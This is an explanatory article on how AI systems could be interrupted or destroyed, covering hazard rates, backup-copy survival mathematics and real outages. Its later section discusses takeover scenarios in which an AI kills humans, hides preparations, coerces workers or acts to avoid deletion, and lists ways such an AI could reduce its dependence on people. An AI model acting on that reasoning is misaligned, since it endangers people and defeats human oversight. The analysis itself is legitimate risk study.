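# What could destroy an AI system, and how its dangers compare with those to humans

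## What it means for an AI system to be destroyed

An artificial intelligence (AI) system such as a chatbot or coding assistant consists of a trained model and the machinery that runs it. The model is a very large set of stored numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. To produce an answer, software loads the weights onto specialised chips in a data centre and computes with them. Every part of the system can fail. A cooling pump can stop, a solar storm can bring down the power grid, a war can destroy the building, or the owner can delete the files. Some of these events would also kill people, while others would hardly affect them.

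How dangerous each event is depends on what counts as destruction, which is harder to define for an AI system than for an animal. An animal has one body and cannot be restarted once that body dies. An AI system can lose any of several things, often without losing the others.

### What can be lost

The smallest loss is the loss of an instance, which is one running copy of the model with any memory it has built up, for example over a long conversation. Companies end instances constantly, since one set of weights can serve many conversations at once. Ending an instance doesn't affect the model, but the instance's memory is lost permanently if nobody has kept the transcript.

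The hardware can also be destroyed. Many AI chips now run hot enough to need liquid cooling, and a leak inside a server shorts its electronics. The operator then typically has to replace the whole machine, according to *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling* (Davis and Bizo, 2023), a briefing for the data-centre research firm Uptime Institute. The weights survive if another machine also holds them. More generally, data are usually held in more than one store at a time, so the reliability of any one store does not determine whether the data survive (*Understanding Data Survivability in Archival Storage Systems*, 2012).

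The weights are lost only when the last stored copy is destroyed. Running them also requires compatible chips, electricity, software that can load them, and someone or something to put all this together. A disaster can therefore make the weights impossible to run while leaving every file readable.

An embodied AI system, which acts through a physical body such as a robot or a vehicle, can also lose that body. If the operator keeps the weights elsewhere, a new robot can run them, but anything the old one had learned and not yet transmitted is lost. *The artificial self*, a paper on how AI systems might draw the boundaries of their own identity, mentions the extreme case of a law that ties an AI to one robot and forbids anyone to pause or copy it. Under such a law, one bad crash could destroy the body, the hardware, the instance and the weights together.

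### Interruption and permanent loss

An interruption is a halt after which the system can restart. Interruptions are frequent in the training of large models. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes training at Meta on clusters of around 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation), where something fails every 18 minutes. In the usual method all the chips have to work at once, so one failure stops the whole job, which then reloads its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state. The restart can take 10 minutes, which leaves 8 minutes of useful work in every 18, or 44%. The Meta team instead restarted only the affected group of chips while the others continued, which raised the useful share to 80%. With either method, the model loses at most a little recent work.

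Permanent loss is a halt after which no copy can run again. It would happen if a firm kept its only copy of a model on one set of disks and a fire destroyed them. The firm could train a replacement on the same data, but it would probably not get the same weights, because ordinary training does not repeat exactly. Salpekar and colleagues had to switch off several optimisations to get identical results from identical runs.

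The length of a halt does not determine whether an AI system has been interrupted or destroyed. If its weights lie in a vault for two centuries until someone builds machines that can run them, the system has been interrupted. This makes the definition awkward to apply, because nobody alive partway through those two centuries could know whether the system had been destroyed.

### What keeps a large system running

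A large AI system stops at very different speeds depending on which of its supplies fails.

A cooling failure leaves the least time to respond. In the most common liquid systems, coolant flows through metal plates fixed to the chips. If the pumps lose power, Davis and Bizo estimate that the computers are affected within seconds. Plates in which the coolant boils allow about 30 to 60 seconds, and tanks in which whole servers sit submerged allow minutes. The chips then slow down, shut themselves off or suffer damage. Air-cooled halls can usually keep running for the minute or so that a backup generator may need to start. Liquid-cooled systems can also be designed to last longer. *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling*, an article by the engineering consultancy Cundall, describes modelling in which temperatures passed their limits within seconds in a design without buffers,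 whereas a store of cold liquid kept a high-density system within limits throughout the failure.

Chips stop as soon as they lose electricity, so data centres run on batteries during an outage until the generators take over. *Right-Sizing UPS Runtime for the Modern Data Center*, by the newsletter writer jasonagee, says these batteries typically lasted 30 minutes in 2010 and last about 5 minutes now. Generators run as long as they have fuel, and *Data center tier comparison*, a chart from the data-centre operator Flexential, lists a minimum of 12 hours of fuel for the most basic class of site. After that, the site needs a fuel delivery or grid power. *Improving performance of backup generators*, a paper from the electrical equipment maker ABB, describes how the switch from batteries to generators failed at an Amazon data centre during a storm. The batteries ran down in about seven minutes,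 the generators needed another ten to stabilise, and service was out for 20 minutes in all. The generators then ran for more than 30 hours without trouble.

A broken chip or network link can halt a training job at once, as has happened at Meta, though software usually handles the failure. In a job on about 32,000 GPUs that Salpekar and colleagues analysed, hardware faults caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. GPU memory accounted for 22.9%, network switches and cables for 5.3%, and cooling for 0.3%. A model already serving users can often spread its work over the remaining machines. If the outside connection fails, the machines keep running but nobody can reach them.

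A lack of spare parts would make an AI system fail more slowly. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovery from hardware failures, cites IBM's experience that 2 to 5% of its AI hardware failed each month, with many faults needing repair by the vendor. If every such failure permanently disabled a machine, half of a fleet would be gone after roughly 14 to 35 months. This assumption is pessimistic because some faults need no new part. Still, *SIGMA* (2025) found that in a cluster of about 2,000 AI chips, repairs waited mainly on outside servicing schedules, even though automatic recovery restarted most interrupted jobs.

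An AI system needs people to maintain it, and how long it could run without them is harder to estimate than for any other supply. At Meta, automation removed most faulty servers, but just seven machines caused 37 interruptions involving corrupted numbers, and engineers took several hours to several days to find a cause. If the staff left, the system would keep running until a fault occurred that automation couldn't handle or the generators ran out of fuel. How long that would take for a whole industry is disputed.

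### Bostrom's grid, with the AI as the thing at risk

Most writing on large disasters is about people. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) describes a risk by its scope (how many people it affects), its intensity (how badly it affects each of them) and its probability. Scope can be personal, local or global. Intensity is endurable if the victims can recover or cope, and terminal if the event kills them or cripples them irreversibly. A lifetime prison sentence counts as terminal. Scope and intensity together form a grid of six cells. The left half of the table gives Bostrom's examples, and the right half extends the grid to AI systems.

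| Scope | Endurable, for people | Terminal, for people | Interruption, for AI | Permanent loss, for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash | A conversation that pauses and resumes | An instance whose memory nobody saved |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide | A data centre without power for 20 minutes | A fire that burns the only copy of a model |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | An existential disaster | A worldwide blackout, followed by a restart | The end of every copy, or of every means to run one |

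Bostrom reserves the term existential risk for risks that are both global and terminal. The definition covers any outcome that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". It does not mention humans, but Bostrom's examples suggest that an event can qualify even if a machine intelligence survives it. The essay's list of ways for intelligent life to go extinct includes a badly programmed superintelligence that annihilates humankind, and that machine would presumably still exist afterwards.

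The biggest difference when the victim is an AI rather than a human is that the intensity of the harm depends on its scope. A flood that drowns a town is terminal for the people in it, wherever else people live, but a flood that wrecks a data centre only interrupts a model that has a copy in another city. An event is terminal for such a model only if it destroys all the copies or the means of running them. Common-cause events, which destroy or disable many copies together, therefore matter a great deal.

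The list of dangers also changes for an AI system. Bostrom leaves solar flares off the extinction list as too unlikely to cause a global, terminal disaster. That judgement concerns human bodies and societies, and it need not hold for a system that stops within minutes of losing electricity. An AI that keeps all its weights but never again has the power to run has met a terminal fate in Bostrom's sense, as has a person imprisoned for life.

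### The hazard rate

To compare dangers one needs a number for how often each of them strikes. The hazard rate, written λ, is the chance per unit of time that something still existing is destroyed. If λ stays constant, then in any short interval dt a surviving system has a chance λ·dt of destruction, so the probability S that it has survived so far shrinks by λ·S·dt. The function that shrinks in this way is

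S(t) = exp(−λt),

where S(t) is the chance of lasting at least a time t. The expected lifetime is 1/λ.

A system with a hazard rate of 1% a year has an expected lifetime of 1/0.01, or 100 years, but its chance of lasting that long is only exp(−0.01 × 100) = exp(−1), about 37%. A minority of very long lives pulls the average up, and the system is more likely than not to be gone after 70 years. Over such periods, small changes in the hazard rate greatly affect the chance of survival. At 0.1% a year, the chance of lasting a century is about 90%, and at 10% a year it is less than one in 20,000.

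When several independent causes can each destroy the same thing, their hazard rates add. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between AI chips, cites the example of a cluster of 100,000 GPUs in which each link between a server's network card and its switch lasts five years on average. The cluster would probably see its first job failure in under half an hour, because five years divided by 100,000 is about 26 minutes. The risks of rare disasters add in the same way, so a dozen dangers that each look negligible can add up to a significant risk.

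The formula has two weaknesses. First, real hazard rates change as hardware ages, political tensions rise and fall, and operators lower the rate by adding backup copies. When the rate changes, λ has to be added up over the whole period instead of multiplied by t. Second, λ is meaningful only for a specified event. Meta's cluster has a failure every 18 minutes on average, which gives it less than a 4% chance of running for an hour without one, but that rate is almost no guide to how long the weights will last.

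### Whether a restored copy is the same system

Suppose a disaster ends every running instance of a model, and the operator later restores it from a backup. Philosophers disagree about whether the old system has survived or a new one has replaced it. The answer may depend partly on what the operator saved. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, distinguishes between copying the weights alone, the weights with their standing instructions, and the entire conversation so far. It also raises the problem of telling which of two copies of an agent is the original.

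Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that a user talks to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, not to the model or the hardware. If so, a backup of the weights alone would not bring that entity back, but a backup that included the conversation plausibly would. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) supports the claim that the fuller backup would restore the entity, on the ground that a functional duplicate with identical memories and dispositions is psychologically continuous with the original. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion on different grounds, holding that a system persists if it remains the same kind of system, with the same profile and levels of trustworthiness.

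*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) distinguishes the persistence of a persona from the persistence of one underlying process that has to live with the consequences of what it does. A backup can restore the persona without the process. Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports a more sceptical view from the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who argues that each step of a model's computation shares so little with the next that nothing persists even through an ordinary conversation. If Birch is right, a restart destroys nothing that would have lasted from one word to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that models carry forward many stored intermediate results, which are far richer than the transcript. But an operator who restarts from a transcript has to compute those results afresh, which leaves open whether the old system continues or a new one begins.

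The hazard rate, λ, depends on whether a restored copy counts as survival. If it does, λ is the rate of events that end every copy or every means of running one. If it does not, every crash that ends an instance is a death, and λ is the rate of ordinary breakdowns and shutdowns. There is no agreement on which view is right, so each danger has two results, one under each view.

There are also three views of which danger matters most. The first, which draws on *Indefinite Survival through Backup Copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012), is that a system with enough copies in enough places would be very hard to destroy by any means. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, defends the second view, that an AI that killed all humans would probably doom itself, because people run its power plants and make its replacement chips. The third view is that the main danger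 is deliberate action by people or other AI systems. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* lists airstrikes, sabotage and kill switches among the threats to an AI that depends on a few data centres.

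## The view that copying makes AI systems hard to destroy

Sandberg and Armstrong concluded that if an entity can make backup copies of itself, and those copies fail independently of one another, it has a chance of surviving forever, and the number of copies it needs grows very slowly over time. Most of the dispute about this view is over whether the copies would fail independently.

### Surviving forever with backup copies

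Let μ be the chance that something destroys any one copy in a given year. For small risks, μ is nearly the same as the hazard rate. If N copies are kept in places that share no dangers, the chance of losing all of them in the same year is μ^N. With a yearly risk of 1%, the chance of losing all of three copies in the same year is one in a million. Sandberg and Armstrong assume that copying is fast enough for the owner to replace every lost copy from a survivor, so each year starts with a full set.

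If N(t) is the number of copies in year t, the chance of getting through that year is 1 − μ^N(t). The chance of surviving forever is the product over all years:

P = (1 − μ^N(1)) × (1 − μ^N(2)) × (1 − μ^N(3)) × …

A fixed number of copies always fails in the end, because the chance of surviving each year is the same number below 1, and multiplying it by itself year after year brings the total chance of survival toward zero. Three copies, each with a 1% chance of failing in a year, have an expected lifetime of a million years, but their chance of lasting ten million is less than one in 20,000.

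The number of copies therefore has to grow. An infinite product of this kind stays above zero if the yearly risks μ^N(t), added up over all future years, have a finite sum. Adding one copy every year achieves this, because μ + μ² + μ³ + … is finite. Sandberg and Armstrong then show that much slower growth is enough. Suppose N(t) = log_a(t), which means that the owner adds one copy each time the elapsed time multiplies by a. By the rules of logarithms,

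μ^log_a(t) = t^log_a(μ).

A sum of powers of t is finite if the exponent is below −1, and log_a(μ) is below −1 if a is less than 1/μ. The base a must also be greater than 1, or the logarithm would not grow. Any a between 1 and 1/μ therefore gives a chance of surviving forever, while with a larger a the owner adds copies too slowly. (Taken literally, the formula starts with log_a(1) = 0 copies. Adding a constant repairs this without affecting the result.)

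With μ at 1%, a can be anything between 1 and 100. Take a = 10, and suppose the owner keeps one copy in the first year, two until year 10, three until year 100, four until year 1,000 and so on. The yearly risks add up to 1% for the first year, 0.09% for the next nine, 0.009% for the next ninety, and so on, for a total of 1.1%. The entity has a nearly 99% chance of surviving forever, and after a billion years it needs only ten copies.

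### How much copying this takes

Sandberg and Armstrong also estimate how fast the owner has to make new copies, but their calculation contains a mistake. They define μ as the proportion of copies lost in each period, then multiply the copying rate R by μ·log_a(n), as if μ were the proportion that survives. This gives a rate that falls towards 1/μ. By this formula, at a risk of 1% a year, the owner would have to turn each surviving copy into about 100 every year, which is far too many.

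The correct number is easy to derive. After a year's losses, (1 − μ)N(t) copies are left on average, and the owner wants N(t+1). The number of new copies needed is

N(t+1) − (1 − μ)N(t) = [N(t+1) − N(t)] + μN(t).

The part in brackets is the growth in the number of copies, which averages almost zero under a logarithmic schedule. The rest replaces lost copies. With ten copies and a 1% annual risk to each, that means 0.1 new copies a year, or one every ten years.

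The paper's conclusion that the required rate of copying is bounded holds if R means the factor by which the surviving copies have to multiply each year. R then tends to 1/(1 − μ), which is about 1.01 in the example, or roughly one new copy a year for every 100 survivors. The total number of new copies needed per year grows without bound, but only with the logarithm of time, so the cost of making them would hardly matter.

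### Falling risks and shared risks

The risk to each copy, μ, may fall over time, for example because storage improves. If μ falls in proportion to 1/t^α, with α between 0 and 1, and the owner continues to replace losses every year, the chance of losing N copies together in year t falls in proportion to 1/t^(αN). These chances have a finite sum once αN is greater than 1, so a fixed number of copies is enough. If the risk falls in inverse proportion to the square root of time, α is 1/2 and three copies would do. Sandberg and Armstrong find instead that the number of copies still has to grow logarithmically, though more slowly than under constant risk. They reach this result because they rescale time so that every unit carries the same risk. Each unit then lasts longer in calendar years than the one before, so an owner who replaces copies once per unit takes longer and longer to respond to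 losses.

Copies may also share some of their risks. Sandberg and Armstrong give a toy example in which a fraction r of the copies always meet the same fate while the rest are independent. M copies then protect as well as 1 + (1 − r)M independent ones. If half the copies share a fate, 12 copies protect as well as seven independent ones. Even if the owner needed the square of the original number of copies, the total would still grow very slowly.

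These results hold only if the chance of losing everything tends to zero as the owner adds copies. If an event could destroy every copy, however many there are, and its yearly chance never falls towards zero, the system cannot survive forever. Sandberg and Armstrong accept this, and expect such common-cause events to matter more in practice than losing many copies separately. The last such danger may be physical, since matter may eventually become too unstable to store information.

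### The floor set by common causes

Suppose each of N copies has an independent 1% chance of being destroyed in a given year, and there is also a 0.1% chance each year of an event that destroys all the copies at once. The chance of losing every copy in a year is then 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01^N.

| Copies | Yearly chance of total loss without the common cause | Yearly chance with the common cause | Expected lifetime with the common cause | Chance of lasting a century with the common cause |
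|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.099% | 91 years | 33% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.110% | 909 years | 89.6% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.1001% | 999 years | 90.5% |
| 10 | 1 in 10^20 | 0.1000% | 1,000 years | 90.5% |

The second copy multiplies the expected lifetime by ten. The third adds 90 years, and the next seven together add about one year. Without the common-cause risk, three copies would last a million years on average. That risk keeps the yearly chance of losing every copy at 0.1% or more, however many copies there are. Replacing lost copies faster doesn't help, because a common-cause event leaves no copy to restore from. Halving the common-cause risk would roughly double the expected lifetime.

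If an AI system has more than a few well-separated copies, its chance of being destroyed depends almost entirely on the common-cause risk. The 0.1% figure is only an illustration. If the true figure is one in a million, the view that copying makes AI systems hard to destroy is right for most practical purposes, but if it is 1%, copying gives rather little protection.

### Errors in stored data

A copy can also decay without any disaster. Cosmic rays and manufacturing defects occasionally flip a single bit, one of the 0s and 1s that computers use to store data. Yampolskiy (2015) points out in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* that such a flip could in principle change how an AI system behaves, for instance if one bit determined whether it was friendly, but he considers this highly unlikely.

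Measured error rates are low but not negligible. *Bit Preservation* (Rosenthal, 2010) describes a test in which the physics laboratory CERN wrote about 97 petabytes (97 billion megabytes) to its storage systems and checked the files over six months. Around 192 million bytes had changed with no recorded error. About two thirds of the damage was permanent, which amounts to roughly 1.2 billionths of the data. Storage has changed since then, but the numbers are useful for scale. At that rate, a model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each would suffer about 100 wrong bits a day.

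Storing extra copies of each bit is a very cheap way to correct errors of this kind. Suppose the operator stores every bit three times and once a day resets all three copies to the majority value. An error then lasts only if two of the three copies flip on the same day. If bits flip independently at the CERN rate, the first lasting error anywhere in the model would take more than a million years to appear, on average. With five copies of each bit, the chance of any lasting error in a billion years is around one in 50 million.

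Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) build on this kind of reasoning in *AGI and Lock-in*, noting that error-correcting codes do better than plain repetition. For a long enough message, a code can make the chance of error arbitrarily small while increasing the storage by only a small constant factor.

Computation is harder to protect than storage, because an error in one step feeds into the next. The simplest remedy is to split the work into parts, run each part on several pieces of hardware and pass on the most common answer. If m units do each operation, the chance that the majority is wrong falls exponentially with m, roughly as e^(−cm) for some constant c. Over w operations, the chance of an error somewhere is about w·e^(−cm). To keep that chance constant as w grows, m has to grow only in proportion to log(w), and the total work in proportion to w·log(w). Going from a million operations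 to a trillion would about double the hardware needed per operation.

The calculations for storage and computation both assume digital data and independent errors. Finnveden and colleagues think independence is a fair assumption for small hardware faults. It fails if a meteor hits the computer, since no error-correcting code can recover data when everything that holds it is destroyed.

### From durable files to a durable civilisation

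Finnveden and colleagues ask whether a society with artificial general intelligence (AGI) could preserve some of its values or institutions, such as a ban on certain weapons, for millions of years. They conclude that this would be technically feasible, and much of their argument is about how hard such an institution would be to destroy.

Error correction repairs small faults, and keeping copies in different places protects against large local ones. An earthquake that destroys a data centre is rare and easy to notice, so the institution can restore the lost data from another site. It could also spread machinery and other resources around the world, so that it could rebuild after losing any one site. Only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could then destroy it.

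Natural catastrophes on that scale are rare. Finnveden and colleagues cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that natural existential risks to humanity are about 1 in 10,000 per century. At a constant rate, that would imply an expected lifetime of a million years. They expect an AI civilisation to last longer, "at least millions of years", because much of the human risk comes from germs, which cannot infect machines, and from dust that blocks the sun and kills crops. Machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust cleared.

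The argument assumes that a dominant institution would prevent deliberate attacks. This institution has uncontested economic and military power, which a large majority of the world's powers have agreed to give it. It can make as many loyal AI systems as it needs, and can watch everyone else closely enough to stop them building weapons of mass destruction. The main exception the argument allows is an attack by an alien civilisation.

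The assumptions are demanding. The AI must do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, including physical work with robots, so that the institution doesn't depend on human labour. People must also have learned how to give AI systems the goals they intend. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such an institution could exist, not that it is likely to. They consider the arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption solid, but are less sure that an AI's goals would stay fixed as it learned new things. To limit drift, the institution could restart an AI from its original state, or have many copies judge a question separately and follow the majority. Voting removes random drift, but not a flaw that all the copies share.

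Their conclusion does not carry over easily to present AI systems, which depend on people and have no armies. Their argument about attack also assumes away much of the danger, because an institution with uncontested dominance has no rival strong enough to bomb its data centres. Their main uncertainty about how such an institution could stay in control is cybersecurity. A hack might cause worldwide problems in a centralised world that it would not cause in a decentralised one, and such a hack would be a common-cause event for an AI system.

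### Copies that fail together

The main objection to this view is that, in practice, copies share software, suppliers and administrators, so they are much less independent than their separate locations make them seem.

Rosenthal made this case about digital archives. Sun Microsystems, a computer maker, advertised a storage system with a mean time to data loss of 2.4 million years. The figure came from a model, since nobody could have observed it. Rosenthal found that such models assume independent failures and bug-free software, although every study of real systems contradicts both assumptions. The models also leave out operator error, which reportedly caused three quarters of all data-loss incidents at the San Diego Supercomputer Center over 20 years. The million-year figures given above for repeated bits are likewise correct only if the errors are independent. The software that compares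 and repairs copies can also have a bug that damages all of them.

An update from the security firm CrowdStrike in July 2024 shows how quickly a shared fault can spread. The firm's Falcon software runs deep inside the operating system of its customers' computers, and several times a day it receives new instructions for detecting attacks. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a type of instruction that had 21 input fields, when the software on customers' machines supplied only 20 values. Tests had missed the mismatch because they accepted any value in the 21st field, so the software never had to read it. On 19 July the firm sent out an instruction that required a specific value in that field, and Windows crashed when the software tried to read a value that didn't exist. The tool that checked instructions before release had passed this one because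 it also expected 21 inputs.

CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage* (2024) reports that the faulty file was live for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, fewer than 1% of all Windows machines. If ten computers each had an independent 1% chance of crashing that morning, the chance of all ten crashing would have been one in 10^20. The crashes were not independent, however far apart the machines were, because the machines all received updates from CrowdStrike.

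CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that over 97% of Windows sensors were online after five days and about 99% after ten, which is within the normal weekly variation. In the terms used here, the outage was an interruption. A shared fault would cause permanent loss only if it erased data instead of crashing machines and also reached the backups. CrowdStrike's update could not have reached a computer that was switched off during those 78 minutes.

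The fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon on 26 September 2025 caused both kinds of loss. It began during work on lithium-ion batteries and destroyed 96 systems, and the operators shut down another 551 to protect them from heat, according to BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services*. Sakshi Post's *South Korea* reported that two weeks later the government raised its count of affected systems from 647 to 709. Officials evidently lacked a full list of the systems they had to restore.

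Data backups were common, but The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) reports that only 28 of the 647 systems (4.3%) had a second server ready to take over, and that none of the 96 destroyed systems did. Recovery was therefore slow. Moon's *NIRS's Daejeon data center fully back online* (2025) reports that 696 of the 709 systems were working again after 49 days. Full recovery took 95 days.

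Of the 96 destroyed systems, 95 had backups of their data. The exception was G-Drive, where officials kept their working documents. It held 858 terabytes, and its storage was too large and slow for the centre to back up externally. About 191,000 civil servants permanently lost the files they had saved there. The fire interrupted the other 95 systems, but their data survived in the backups. This supports Sandberg and Armstrong's point about the value of a second copy.

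The causes of the fire support the objection. A state audit found that unlicensed subcontractors had worked on the batteries without switching off the power (*Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire*, The Korea Times, 2026). Five months earlier, an official had refused a fire inspection because the server rooms were a security zone. The auditors put the damage at 351.1 billion won, including social costs, about six times the centre's own estimate. The same management was responsible for the fire risk and the missing backup, so a second building under its control might have had the same weaknesses.

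Neither case involved the loss of an AI model, and neither gives a yearly rate for common-cause events. But they show that faults in shared software and management can happen far more often than the coincidences in Sandberg and Armstrong's calculations.

### Keeping copies in separate failure domains

Defenders of the first view can reply that a common cause affects only some systems, and that an owner can also keep copies on systems it doesn't affect. Engineers call the set of equipment that one fault can bring down a failure domain. Linux and macOS computers, for instance, were outside the failure domain of the CrowdStrike update because they do not use the faulty file. A company that ran half its servers on Linux would have kept that half running.

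In the earlier example, suppose the owner divides the ten copies equally between two domains with different software and administrators. Each domain still has a 0.1% yearly chance of losing all its copies to a common cause, but now only a tenth of that risk, 0.01% a year, comes from events that would hit both. The chance that separate events destroy both domains in the same year is less than one in a million. The expected lifetime rises from 1,000 years to about 9,900. The floor remains, but almost all of it now comes from events that would hit both domains.

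Sandberg and Armstrong propose similar redundancy for the systems that look after the copies. A single program that detects and replaces lost copies may fail, so the owner should run several independent ones, with a further system to replace those that break. This does not protect against an outside event that strikes all the copies and the systems that look after them.

Both organisations in the cases above have moved in this direction. CrowdStrike now releases such instructions to a small group of machines before the rest, and lets customers choose when and where to install them. The South Korean government plans to run its 76 most important systems at two data centres and restore service within an hour of a disaster, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't targets one-hour recovery for key information systems* reports. It also intends to copy 121 of the Daejeon systems to another centre in real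 time. That would protect against another fire but less well against an administrator's mistake, because a live copy also reproduces deletions. An offline copy left untouched for a month is safer in that respect.

Rosenthal observes that several identical storage systems are considerably cheaper to buy and run than several different ones, which is one reason large archives end up with copies that share the same faults. This extra cost matters less for the weights of an AI model. A trillion 16-bit weights take up two terabytes, a 500th of a petabyte. At the 2007 prices Rosenthal quotes, keeping a petabyte on disk cost about $1.5 million a year, so keeping a copy of the weights would have cost about $3,000 a year.

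The need for secrecy may limit copying more than cost does. The weights of a leading model are valuable, and each additional company or administrator with a copy makes theft more likely. A developer that fears theft more than loss will keep fewer copies, and let fewer people hold them, than it would if its only aim were for the model to survive.

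## The view that AI systems would not outlast the people who maintain them

Copies of a model in two countries, with different software and different owners, still all depend on people to keep their sites running. If everyone who does this work died, every copy of every model would lose its electricity, repairs and supply of new chips. AI Impacts therefore argues that an AI that killed all humans would probably destroy itself too.

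The argument is a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who claimed in 2022 that losing a conflict with a very capable AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts points out that both sides can lose a conflict. Data centres draw power from a grid whose plants need human operators and a constant supply of spare parts. GPUs last about five to seven years, and making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, with only a few firms at each step, scattered across the globe. Engineers carry much of the necessary knowledge in their heads and pass it on through apprenticeship, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

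### Objections and replies

A very capable AI might work out how to do all of this itself. AI Impacts replies that it couldn't be confident of success without trying every step, so killing everyone first would mean risking its future on untested skills. Robots with human-level dexterity would reduce that risk, but most people have that dexterity and still find a new trade hard to learn.

The AI could practise making semiconductors or maintaining its own grid beforehand, but people would notice this much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. It could also force or persuade skilled workers to keep everything going while it learned. AI Impacts thinks this would be difficult because the AI would need all the relevant people, who live in many countries, rather than just a small group chosen for being easy to persuade.

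An AI might also not care whether it survives. AI Impacts accepts that its argument applies only to an AI with long-term goals, which it can pursue only if it survives. But an AI without such goals would also have less reason to seize power and kill people, though murder-suicide would still be possible, as it is among humans.

These replies assume that the AI can wait. An AI that expected its developers to delete it next week might prefer a small chance of surviving by running a chip industry itself to no chance of surviving at all. An AI might also overestimate its own abilities and kill everyone, even if the argument is correct and it could not last without people to maintain it.

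A published comment on the essay makes a different criticism. The commenter agrees that a power-seeking AI would need people for more than zero days, but says the interesting question is how many more. The commenter argues that the essay doesn't help answer this because it never approaches the problem as an AI trying to solve it would, and so misses "obvious partial mitigations". The comment gives no examples, but the AI could, for instance, stockpile chips, run fewer copies of itself, or move to a site with its own solar panels.

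Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND adds a reason why an AI would have to solve these problems early. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he describes his team's study of whether an AI could cause human extinction with nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change. They concluded that it would need to aim for extinction, control the relevant physical systems, get human help and keep it hidden for long enough, and be able to carry on without people. It would have to manage without people before everyone was dead, because society would collapse first and the AI would have to take further action against the survivors.

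### What would happen if all maintenance stopped

Suppose everyone died on the same day and left all the machinery switched on. Nobody has tested how long a power grid would then keep running, so the order of failures has to be inferred from how the parts work.

At first little would change on the power grid, since automatic controls match generation to demand from second to second. Human operators handle larger tasks, such as rerouting power after a line fails, and without them a single fault could spread. Gas plants run only while the pipelines hold their pressure. Coal plants usually keep fuel on site, but the equipment that feeds it to the boilers jams and needs clearing. Nuclear reactors typically shut themselves down if they lose their connection to the grid. Most large grids would probably fail within hours or days.

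Data centres would switch to their batteries and generators, but nobody would deliver more fuel. When the fuel ran out, the cooling pumps and chips would stop. Within a week or two, nearly all of the world's AI systems would probably be off.

AI systems could stop running even if the workers they depend on survive. University of Alaska Fairbanks' *New Paper on Artificial Intelligence, Solar Storms and Pandemics* describes research on threats to electricity, including an extreme pandemic in which people in critical industries might be too afraid to go to work. In that case, the survivors could later restart the machines, and the AI systems would only have been interrupted.

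A few sites might last for months because they have their own power, such as a hydroelectric dam or solar panels with batteries. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of what would stop them. It covers 855 days of records from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois with 1,168 GPUs. The whole system went down eight times. Networks caused three outages, file systems two, maintenance two, and a tornado that disturbed the power supply caused one. GPU errors caused none. Excluding maintenance, the system went down about once every 140 days, and staff had to restart it.

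Individual servers on Delta needed manual intervention more often. Each GPU contains a small control processor, and when it stopped responding, staff had to reboot the server by hand. Each server had this failure about once every 82 days on average, and one failure left a server unavailable for 23 hours. An AI with administrative access to its own machines could send the reboot command itself, so this failure would stop only a system that had not been set up to run without staff. But it would need a robot to replace a worn-out pump or a burnt-out power supply.

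The weights would last longer than the ability to run them. Flash drives store data as electric charge, which leaks away over years without power. Magnetic tape in a cool, dry vault can remain readable for decades. The error correction described earlier would stop when the computers did, and errors would accumulate until there were too many to correct from the remaining copies.

If some people survived, they could restart a model from a readable copy at any time during those decades. If nobody survived and no machine could do the work, the AI would be permanently lost even if its weights were intact on tape.

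### How often AI chips fail

The five-to-seven-year lifetime of a GPU would limit how long an AI could last only if the AI had already secured its own power, cooling and repairs. Measured failure rates vary widely, mainly because most faults leave the chip usable.

The best-known figures are from Meta's training of Llama 3 in 2024. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that the run used 16,384 GPUs and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. GPU faults caused 30.1% of these and GPU memory faults caused 17.2%, for a total of about 200. If every one of those faults had destroyed a GPU, Meta would have lost 1.2% of its GPUs in 54 days, or about 8% a year.

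Most of the recorded GPU failures probably didn't destroy the chip. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 504 newer GPUs over 55 days in 2025 and records 17 failures. Ten of these produced an error code from the GPU's driver. The standard response is to restart the program for two of the ten, reset the GPU for six and reboot the server for two, rather than replace the chip. Counting all 17 failures as dead chips would give a loss rate of 22% a year, which is far too high.

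The Delta records show the same pattern over a longer period. Cui and colleagues counted 63,253 errors on the system's 848 GPUs of one generation. More than half were memory errors of a single type, and one faulty GPU produced 99% of those. Double-bit memory errors, which the hardware can detect but not correct, affected only six GPUs, which staff probably replaced. Those six amount to 0.3% of the GPUs a year, not counting chips that failed in other ways.

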